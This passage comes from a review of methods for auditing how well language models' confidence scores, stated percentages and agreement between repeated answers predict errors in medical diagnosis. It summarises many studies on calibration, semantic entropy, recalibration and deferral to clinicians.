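This narrow range explains the calibration results. Mistral's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for arrhythmia and 0.21 for heart failure. A program that answered 33% for every patient would have similar errors of about 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. Mistral's error for sepsis was slightly lower than a conventional classifier's 0.09, but only because sepsis happened to be common in this group.

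Stated confidence was unstable as well as uninformative. Llama3's percentages for heart failure had a calibration error of 0.77, which fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. Knowing a patient's sex doesn't improve predictions of heart failure nearly that much, so the addition probably changed the number the model tended to write for every patient.

The conventional classifier, which combined many small decision trees, predicted all three diseases better than the language models' own scores did. It had trained on patients from the same hospital, whereas the language models had seen no examples. That could explain why the classifier did better, but not why the language models did no better than chance with data that included temperature, blood pressure and white cell count, which all bear on sepsis.

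The classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations came closest to matching the conventional one, and nearly did so for sepsis. The models therefore held information about the disease that their token probabilities and stated percentages did not reflect. Similarly, II-Medical-8B held information that its answers did not reflect when it gave the same letter for almost every note. However, the information in the activations may not have been medical knowledge. The prompt contained the laboratory values, and if the activations only carried those values forward, the classifier could have learned their link to sepsis from the 660 patients.

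### Token probabilities on exams and open-ended cases

Token probabilities predict correct answers to exam questions much better than stated confidence does. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The probability of the answer's letter predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with the other models in between. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70. The best cut-off for GPT-4o was a letter probability close to 100%. Above it, 98% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 66% below it.

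The exam format removes several of the problems described above. A letter has no synonyms, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, and each question has exactly one correct option. Prediction is also easier because the score only has to indicate whether the model's choice matches the answer key, regardless of how often the disease occurs in a particular hospital. Gao and colleagues also used letters, so the format can't fully explain their poor results. Much of the difference may be because exam questions resemble the models' training text far more closely than a string of laboratory values does.

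Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods on 583 cases. When they asked for open-ended diagnoses, the methods based on token probabilities performed inconsistently. One of these, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had an AUROC of 0.766 for Llama-3.1 on cases adapted from exam questions but 0.501, about chance, on synthetic doctor-patient conversations. An auditor who had validated the method only on the exam cases would not have known that it fails on the conversations.

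Access is the bigger obstacle with proprietary models. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. OpenAI no longer provides them when reasoning is on, so the good result for GPT-4o doesn't give auditors a method for its successors.

### How the question changes the stated confidence

Researchers ask for stated confidence in several ways. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Others show the model its own answer in a second prompt and ask for a rating. Still others ask for a score for every option, or for the few most likely diagnoses with a score for each. These methods don't all measure the same quantity. When a fracture is unlikely, for example, a model should report high confidence in the answer "no fracture" but a low probability of fracture.

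A model asked for its confidence in a diagnosis can instead give the probability of disease. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, published in June 2026, tested three older models on X-rays of children's wrists and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-4o mostly gave high scores with "yes" and low scores with "no", as if the score were the probability of a fracture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave high scores with both answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images. All three had an AUROC close to 0.5. But the study converted a "no" with a confidence of 10 into a 90% probability of fracture, which may have made GPT-4o's scores look less informative than they were.

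The prompt's wording can also change how well confidence follows the evidence. Ren and colleagues revealed each case in six stages, from 1% to 100% of the information, and compared GPT-4.1's average confidence with its accuracy at each stage. When the prompt asked directly for a score, the correlation was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. When it asked for several candidate diagnoses with scores, the correlations were 0.27, 0.59 and 0.55. Each correlation is calculated from the averages at six stages, so a high one means that confidence rises as information accumulates. The model could still be equally confident about right and wrong diagnoses at any given stage.

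*Verbalized Uncertainty in Medical AI* (2026) reports that medical language models were overconfident when asked for a single diagnosis and underconfident when asked for their top five. This may be because a model asked for five diagnoses divides its confidence among them. An audit should therefore use the same prompt wording as the product under test, because a calibration result for one prompt may not hold for another.

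### Stated confidence on medical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) compared 12 models on 655 exam questions from five specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice without changing the clinical details, which made 1,965 questions in all. The models had to score every answer option so that the scores added up to 100%.

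The less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time, and its confidence averaged 74.5% when it was right and 76.4% when it was wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident overall. It was right 73.8% of the time, but its confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. This 5.4-point gap was the largest of any model (the smallest was 0.6 points), but it was still too small for a clinician to use in deciding which answers to check.

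*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer proprietary models on 2,000 undergraduate-level questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models answered first, then rated their confidence in response to a second prompt. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o.

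These errors are small, but a low calibration error alone doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Averages across specialties also hide differences. The mean error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, which could account for some of this difference.

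### Harder cases and medical images

The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues included three of the same models, so it gives a rough idea of how they do on harder material. The cases came from a Korean ultrasound society's online quiz, whose participants had a median accuracy of 59%. The table compares the two studies, using each model's first answer to the ultrasound cases.

| Model | Exam questions answered correctly | Calibration error | Ultrasound cases answered correctly | Calibration error |
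|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 74.5% | 0.208 |

All three models that appear in both studies were much worse calibrated on the ultrasound cases. Their accuracy fell by 24 to 42 points, and their stated confidence evidently fell much less. The prompts differed between the studies, and 94 cases is a small sample, but the same pattern appears within a single study of an open model. Senoglu and colleagues tested Google's MedGemma-4B on three sets of questions about medical images. As accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.5% to 23.8% across the sets, calibration error rose from 0.146 to 0.445 to 0.656. A model whose stated confidence stayed between 85% and 90% on all three sets would produce roughly these errors.

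Larger models and different prompts don't reliably fix overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion weights on questions about radiology images, and all were overconfident. In 15 comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one from the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in 8 and worse in 7. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.243 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and 0.419 on open questions. Asking for several candidate answers helped most, but it lowered the error on open questions only to 0.356.

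Senoglu and colleagues had more success with further training, which cut MedGemma's average calibration error from 0.416 to 0.155. On the hardest questions, however, the AUROC remained at about 0.51. The training lowered the model's stated confidence on those questions, but that confidence still did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Outsiders can't apply this method to a proprietary model because it requires changing the weights.

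Proprietary models can also state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, published in August 2026, ChatGPT's average confidence was 75.1% when it read an electrocardiogram correctly and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's averages were 93.9% and 92.7%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

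### Are newer models better calibrated?

OpenAI's newer models are better calibrated than GPT-4o. GPT-5's calibration error was half of GPT-4o's on the exam questions and well under half on the ultrasound cases. The smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fell between the two on the exam questions, with errors of 0.091 and 0.092. How well GPT-5's confidence tracks its accuracy still depends on the task. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between the model's confidence and its accuracy, whereas *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found a strong positive one for decisions about hip impingement.

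More recent models can also be underconfident. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 clinical details and a photograph for each of 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth. Each model had to assign probabilities to the four possible diseases and rate its confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% or more).

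Claude was right more often than Gemini (92% of cases compared with 86%) but was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.251 compared with 0.083. Claude rated its confidence as moderate in 94 cases and was right in 97.9% of them, so the label greatly understated its accuracy. Its confidence ratings were still useful for finding mistakes, because 14 of its 16 errors were among the 18 answers it rated low.

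This is the most encouraging result for stated confidence in a recent proprietary model. However, the task was much easier than ordinary diagnosis because every patient had one of four known, equally common diseases. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models that clinicians now use, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurements on them.

### Uncertainty expressed in words

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they see words such as "likely" or "possible", or no qualification at all. Patients may be particularly exposed to errors stated without qualification. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a May 2026 study of explanations written for patients, found that 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high self-rated confidence. The proportion was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok.

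Models also remove uncertainty that doctors express in their notes. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,184 annotations from 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries and radiology and pathology reports. Each annotation pairs a medical concept, such as pneumonia, with the words that show how certain the writer was. The five annotation levels are certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and mentioned only as something to check.

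Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) either summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them in plain language for patients. They often left out the concept. When they kept it, they preserved the original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time, and turned 38% to 45% of the annotated statements into definite claims. An explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty raised the share preserved to 63% at best. The plain-language versions for patients lost more than the summaries for clinicians.

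The failure doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the words. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single statements and asked for the level of certainty, it was right 78.4% of the time. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a rule-based program made the annotations, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct. About a third of the annotations also mark a condition as absent, so they involve no doubt.

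The benchmark measures whether a model preserves a doctor's uncertainty, not whether it expresses its own. But a model that drops "possible" from "possible pneumonia" when summarising may do the same when it writes a diagnosis, so an auditor shouldn't treat an unqualified diagnosis as a sign that the evidence was strong. Dropping the qualifier also matters when a second model uses the summary to suggest a diagnosis, because the summary omits the doctor's doubt.

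### Recognising when the evidence is insufficient

A model can be right about a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient with stomach pain and a fever. Food poisoning may turn out to be the correct diagnosis, but the same symptoms also fit appendicitis and a urinary tract infection. A confidence score that predicts only whether the answer is right doesn't show that more questions are needed.

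Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models, called ConfiDx, to detect uncertain diagnoses, meaning those where the patient's note lacks the evidence to satisfy published diagnostic criteria. They collected hospital notes on heart, liver and hormonal diseases, removed the stated diagnoses, and marked the evidence for each criterion. They then deleted some of this evidence from half of the notes and trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, to output a diagnosis, a judgement of whether the evidence was sufficient, and an explanation of both.

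Before this training, the best of the four models scored only 0.057 for recognising uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a tendency to treat a note as containing all the necessary evidence. After training, the scores ranged from 0.594 to 0.658. The improvement carried over only partly to new settings, with an average score of 0.471 for diseases absent from the training data and 0.497 for notes from a second hospital.

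On 20 published case reports, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient 45% to 65% of the time, while the ConfiDx models did so 80% to 90% of the time. The prompt gave the larger models the correct diagnosis and its criteria, so they only had to check the criteria against the note. With 20 reports, a single case changes a score by five percentage points. Developers have since replaced all these proprietary models.

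ConfiDx also learned from artificial uncertainty. Deleting a laboratory result only makes information missing, whereas real patients may have findings that conflict or that meet the criteria for two diseases. When ConfiDx judges the evidence insufficient, it doesn't give the probability of the disease. In a test on 200 cases, medical experts working alone outperformed ConfiDx on every part of the task, although their recognition of uncertainty improved by 10.7% with its help.

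Training of this kind requires access to the weights, but Ren and colleagues developed a related method, MedConf, that works through text alone. It retrieves medical references about a model's suggested diagnosis and has the model list the expected symptoms. The model then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and gives a confidence score based on these marks. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. MedConf scores this diagnosis at only 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing.

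With Llama-3.1 on the synthetic conversations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average is easy to beat because some of those methods performed close to chance. MedConf's score still comes from the model and needs checking against real outcomes, but a clinician can compare the list of missing symptoms with the patient's note and ask about them.

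## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal uncertainty?

An auditor who submits the same case to a model many times can see whether its diagnoses differ, which a single run can't show. This requires only the model's text output, so it works even on reasoning models whose developers withhold token probabilities.

The simplest measure is sample consistency, the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy also reflects how the other answers are distributed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and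 sometimes KRAS G12D.

### Grouping the answers and measuring the spread

The auditor first collects the answers, then groups those that mean the same, and finally calculates

entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*. Suppose a model answers a case 20 times, with 12 answers for pulmonary embolism, 5 for pneumonia and 3 for a heart attack. The shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the three terms are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.28, so the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all 20 answers agreed and about 3.00 if all 20 differed. Sample consistency is 60%.

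Suppose 7 of the 12 answers use the term "pulmonary embolism" and 5 use "PE". If the auditor doesn't merge them, the groups have 7, 5, 5 and 3 answers. The entropy rises to 1.35 nats and sample consistency falls to 35%, although the model's diagnoses haven't changed. A model that wrote "PE" ten times and "pulmonary embolism" ten times would have an entropy of 0.69 nats, although every answer gives the same diagnosis.

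Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, and they had GPT-3.5 judge this. The rule handles abbreviations well, but it can separate answers that differ only in detail. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in different groups. That separation is appropriate only if the difference would change the treatment.

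The full version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. The discrete version, used in the example above, only counts answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on life sciences, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone.

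A diagnostic answer may contain a list of diseases and a paragraph of explanation, so two answers can partly agree. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the original model these questions several times and measured the entropy for each claim. An auditor could do the same with a differential diagnosis, or ask only for the most likely disease. Asking for one disease is simpler, but it changes the task and does not show whether the model would have listed the dangerous alternatives.

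### Tests on medical questions

Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, compared sample consistency with token probabilities and stated confidence. They used 418 licensing-exam questions with the answer options removed, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 questions written at Stanford. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B answered each question 15 times, and physicians graded the answers.

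The team measured agreement among the 15 answers in two ways. They had GPT-4 count how many matched the most common answer, and they calculated how similar the answers' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were. The embedding method separated right answers from wrong ones best, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's counts. Token probabilities and stated confidence mostly stayed below 0.70, though stated confidence did best for Llama3 on diagnosis.

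The embedding scores were poorly calibrated. They clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, even though GPT-4 was right on only 32% of the journal's cases. Two short texts that name different diseases can still have similar embeddings, so a similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. A hospital with enough cases of known diagnosis could measure how often answers with a given score are right. Without such cases, the counts are safer because they were much closer to the observed accuracy.

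Nearly all the methods did better on diagnosis than on choosing a treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest this may be because several treatments can be partly right. If a model alternates between two acceptable drugs, its answers have high entropy, but either drug might be fine for the patient.

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, August 2025) tested semantic entropy by putting 1,670 questions from the British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology to GPT-4o ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is. On 105 questions for which specialists judged the answers, the figures were 0.97 and 0.57. The high 0.97 comes from a small subset, and the grouping step succeeded for only 30% of all the questions.

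In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested discrete semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of all the questions and on 76.3% of the 334 with low entropy. Much of this gain comes from the mix of questions, because 294 of the 334 asked only about the type of scan, the plane of the image or the organ shown, which GPT-4o usually got right anyway. At its overall accuracy for each kind of question, GPT-4o would have scored about 69% on the same mix. Semantic entropy helped separate harder kinds of question from easier ones, but it was much less useful for telling right from wrong answers within one kind.

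### Newer models on ultrasound cases

The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues, which ran each case 20 times, is the best comparison on more recent proprietary models. They devised a combined score that multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. An answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.60 × 80 = 48. The table shows the AUROC for each measure.

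| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Share of the most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Repetition helped greatly with Gemini, whose stated confidence was almost useless, but not with Claude. With 94 cases, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

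Agreement was not well calibrated either. GPT-5's share of matching answers had a calibration error of 0.206, slightly worse than the 0.176 for its first stated confidence. The combined score reduced the error to 0.098. Part of this improvement comes from multiplying two fractions, which gives a result no higher than either and so helps when both are too high. The same calculation would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model. Han and colleagues designed the score after seeing these data, so it needs testing on new cases.

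### When the facts are too few

Repeated answers can agree because the evidence is strong, or because the model defaults to one diagnosis when symptoms are vague. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has learned to associate fever with flu may answer "flu" every time. The agreement between its answers would suggest certainty, even though a doctor would ask more questions.

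Their benchmark can expose this problem because it presents each case in stages. Only 11 of its 27 methods are black-box, and eight of those measure agreement between answers. As GPT-4.1 received more information, its diagnoses became more accurate, but the share of matching answers did not reliably rise with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.83 on cases adapted from exams, 0.36 on one set of doctor-patient dialogues and only 0.11 on the other set, which was synthetic.

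The best agreement method for GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. Stated confidence did better on both sets of dialogues, but Savage and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The difference may be partly because they always gave the models the complete case. Agreement seems to work better when the question contains enough information to have one answer.

Ren and colleagues mainly conclude that a diagnosis can fit the known facts even when those facts are too few, as in their food poisoning example. Repeating the question can't supply the missing facts.

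MedConf, an alternative method, checks the patient's account against the symptoms expected for the suggested disease. The model draws these symptoms from the 15 most relevant passages in PubMed, textbooks, Wikipedia and a clinical reference, and rates how important each symptom is to the diagnosis. The absence of a decisive symptom should lower the confidence score more than the absence of a minor one.

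MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.672 to 0.796 across two models and three datasets, and was higher than any other method's in each comparison. The importance ratings seem to matter, since removing them lowered the AUROC for Llama-3.1 on the synthetic dialogues to 0.639, from either 0.722 or 0.772 (two tables in the paper give different figures).

The researchers also used the scores to decide when a program should stop questioning a simulated patient and give a diagnosis. With MedConf, consultations averaged about 18 utterances and 36% of the diagnoses were correct. Consultations were the same length when the program used agreement between answers, but only 30% of the diagnoses were correct. Using stated confidence was as accurate as using MedConf, but consultations averaged 25 utterances. With token probabilities, the program stopped after about five utterances and only 24% of its diagnoses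 were correct.

If the first diagnosis is wrong but shares most of its symptoms with the right one, MedConf's score could still be high. An accuracy of 36% with simulated patients is also far too low for clinical use, however good the confidence score is.

### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a model that learned a common misconception from its training data. If a model has learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, it may give that wrong answer in all 20 runs, which would make the entropy zero.

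Wienholt and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. On the 125 questions about abnormalities, the type in the set closest to diagnosis, GPT-4.1 gave 31 answers with low entropy, and only three of them were correct. That is 9.7%, lower than its 12.8% on all 125, so agreement between repeated answers gave no reason to trust them on these questions.

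Majority voting has the same weakness. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in the ultrasound study from 48.9% to 55.3%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly, from 74.5% to 72.3%. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini's errors were systematic, in which case more votes can't correct them.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to provoke such errors. Each question contains a familiar pattern that points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but was born without a brain. In others, the right choice is to ask for more information before acting.

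Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and found that even the best models were overconfident, meaning each model's repeated answers agreed with one another far more often than they were correct. Smaller models were less accurate and even more overconfident.

Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight correctly in at most 4 of 15. The other three fell in between. The model was therefore usually decisive on questions that were hard for physicians, and wrong almost as often as right.

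These questions are deliberately unusual, so they don't show how often consistent errors occur in a clinic. The models date from around the end of 2024, and newer reasoning models may do better. But the results show that the method can fail when a patient only appears to be a textbook case.

Even when the model is right, its repeated answers may also fail to show how uncertain the diagnosis is. Suppose the evidence gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 55% and pneumonia 45%. A model that always names the more probable disease will answer "pulmonary embolism" 20 times out of 20, and it will do the same when the probability is 99%. The spread of answers would match these probabilities only if the model named each disease as often as it occurs in such patients, and developers don't train models to do this. An auditor needs cases with known diagnoses to find out how often answers with a sample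 consistency of 60% are correct.

### Temperature, number of runs and cost

Temperature directly affects how much the answers vary. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability of each next token and rescales the results to sum to one. If a single token decided the diagnosis in the earlier example, the probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 would become 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The entropy would fall from 0.94 to 0.60 nats without any change in what the model had learned. At a temperature of zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so agreement can't be used to measure uncertainty.

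Savage and colleagues found no difference in discrimination between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. This is plausible, because a lower temperature can make every case look more certain without changing which cases look most certain. Temperature is more likely to affect calibration, so an auditor should fix it and report it. Han and colleagues used 1.0 throughout because they couldn't change it on the reasoning models. Someone testing a consumer app usually can't see the setting.

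A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If 12 of 20 answers agree, the long-run share could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. A diagnosis that the model gives in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs and a 60% chance in 10. This matters if the rare answer is a dangerous disease. Fewer runs may be enough to rank cases by uncertainty, and Han and colleagues found that their results stabilised at about 10 runs.

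Repeating a question is slow with reasoning models. Running GPT-5 twenty times in a row on a single ultrasound case took an average of 29 minutes and used about 128,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4o took two minutes. Running the requests at the same time is faster but costs just as much.

Grouping the answers can cost more than generating them. In the 2025 preprint of their radiology study, Wienholt and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.72 per question for 15 answers from GPT-4o, including $0.61 for checking which answers meant the same thing. They compared every answer with every other in both directions, which takes 210 checks. Farquhar and colleagues compared each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which takes far fewer checks when most answers agree.

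These costs are manageable for an audit, and outsiders have already run one on a large scale. *Do No Harm?* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of medical chatbots on the web. About 21% of the most popular chatbots had an entropy of 2.5 or more, compared with 90% of the least popular. Entropy values are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the number of answers and the base of the logarithm. Wienholt and colleagues used base 10, which would turn the 0.94 nats of the earlier example into 0.41.

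### Rewording the case and asking other models

An auditor can also change details that shouldn't matter. Kim and colleagues ran models at a temperature of zero where they could, and introduced variation by changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. None of the patients was an infant, so the change was medically insignificant. If the diagnosis changes, it depends on an irrelevant detail, which repeating an identical prompt might not reveal.

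Rewording a question can change a model's answer even on simple tasks. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test in which a model looked up facts in patients' records. Each of the 1,664 questions was asked in two wordings. In 35 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong, and in 16 of those, only about 1% of the questions, the error was clinically significant. Wording has more room to affect a diagnosis, which the model can't simply look up in the record.

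Rewording also affects the confidence scores. Ren and colleagues added paraphrased repeats of one or two exchanges to the synthetic dialogues. The repeats gave Llama-3.1 no new information, but for a typical case, stated confidence varied by 48% of its average, agreement between answers by 24% and MedConf by 12%. An auditor who rewords cases needs a clinician to check that the medical content is unchanged, because replacing "chest pressure" with "chest pain" may change the clinical meaning.

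Asking several models could expose an error that one of them always repeats. Savage and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison, arguing that it is too expensive for clinical use, especially since every model would have to meet the security rules for patient data. An auditor working with invented or de-identified cases has less reason to avoid using several models.

Different models can make the same mistake. One of Kim and colleagues' questions concerns a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which come from different companies, gave wrong answers stating that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead. Models trained on much of the same text do not make errors independently, so a second model's agreement should raise an auditor's confidence less than an independent test result would.

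## How can a confidence score be turned into a known error rate?

With enough cases whose diagnoses are known, an auditor can count how often answers with a given confidence score were wrong. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so this works for a stated percentage, the share of repeated answers that agree, or any cruder score. A hospital can then correct the score, use it to decide which answers a clinician must check, or use it to build lists of diagnoses that include the right one at a chosen rate.

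### Recalibrating on local cases

Model B in the earlier example gave 95% confidence to answers that were right 80% of the time, and 45% to answers that were right 20% of the time. The simplest correction, histogram binning, replaces each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Model B then gives 80% and 20%, the same as model A, and its calibration error falls from 0.20 to zero.

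Platt scaling fits a smooth curve, which is more practical when the scores take many values:

logit(corrected score) = *a* × logit(score) + *b*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For model B, *a* = 0.88 and *b* = −1.21 turn 95% into 80% and 45% into 20%. Temperature scaling is the same formula without *b*, so it can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that it therefore can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. Gemma3-1B, one of the 11 small open models Shen tested on general questions, had a calibration error of 0.687 on school science questions, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

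Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, so it can follow an irregular pattern, but with few cases it also fits noise. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean calibration error of 0.341 for probes that judged medical statements from a model's activations. Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234. An auditor can apply the same corrections to scores obtained through text.

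Recalibration can't add information. Shen also proves that a strictly rising curve, such as the ones Platt scaling normally produces, leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*. Google's open model MedGemma-27B classified small images of colon tissue and stated the same confidence for 96% of them. It was right on 40.6%. An auditor could remove nearly all the calibration error by replacing the usual value with 40.6%, but still couldn't use the score to tell which answers to distrust.

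Recalibration can lower a model's error and still lead to worse treatment decisions. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested predictions for sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. The models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and recalibration greatly improved their Brier scores. But Platt scaling squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range, and for the two cancers it reduced the net benefit, which weighs correctly treated patients against needlessly treated ones. If every patient has a probability near 50%, almost all fall on the same side of a treatment threshold. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, gave the best overall results.

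The labelled cases should come from the place where clinicians will use the model, because disease frequencies differ between settings. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, for example, researchers set aside 20% of the cases from a new site to recalibrate a classifier of skin conditions.

### Sending uncertain answers to a clinician

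A deferral rule keeps the answers that score above a threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The auditor reports how many answers the rule keeps and how many of those are wrong.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM, the model they later tuned to make Med-PaLM, answer each MedQA exam question 41 times. They withheld its answer when too few of the 41 agreed. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the remaining questions rose to as much as 82.5%, compared with 67.6% on the whole exam.

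In 1,000 such questions, the model would answer 550 and get about 96 wrong. A clinician would have to handle the 450 it withheld, although the model would have been right on roughly half of them. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. It shows that agreement helped predict whether an answer was correct, but an error rate of 17.5% among answers that nobody checked is far too high for unsupervised use.

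In newer results, the usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues summarised accuracy on the kept answers across many deferral rates and compared it with deferring at random. Using MedGemma's stated confidence to choose which answers to defer changed this measure by −0.004 on one set of images and +0.037 on another, relative to random deferral. Gemma-3, the general model from which Google made MedGemma, gained 0.114 and 0.115. When the team reworded the instructions as a series of steps, MedGemma gained 0.112 and 0.141 on a subset of the images. They had chosen the original prompt for its accuracy, before looking at confidence. An auditor who plans to defer answers should compare prompts on both accuracy and the usefulness of stated confidence.

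Agreement among five versions of the prompt also worked, with gains of 0.123 and 0.106. Both models were too inaccurate for clinical use whichever rule was used, since even Gemma-3 was right on only 35.5% of the images.

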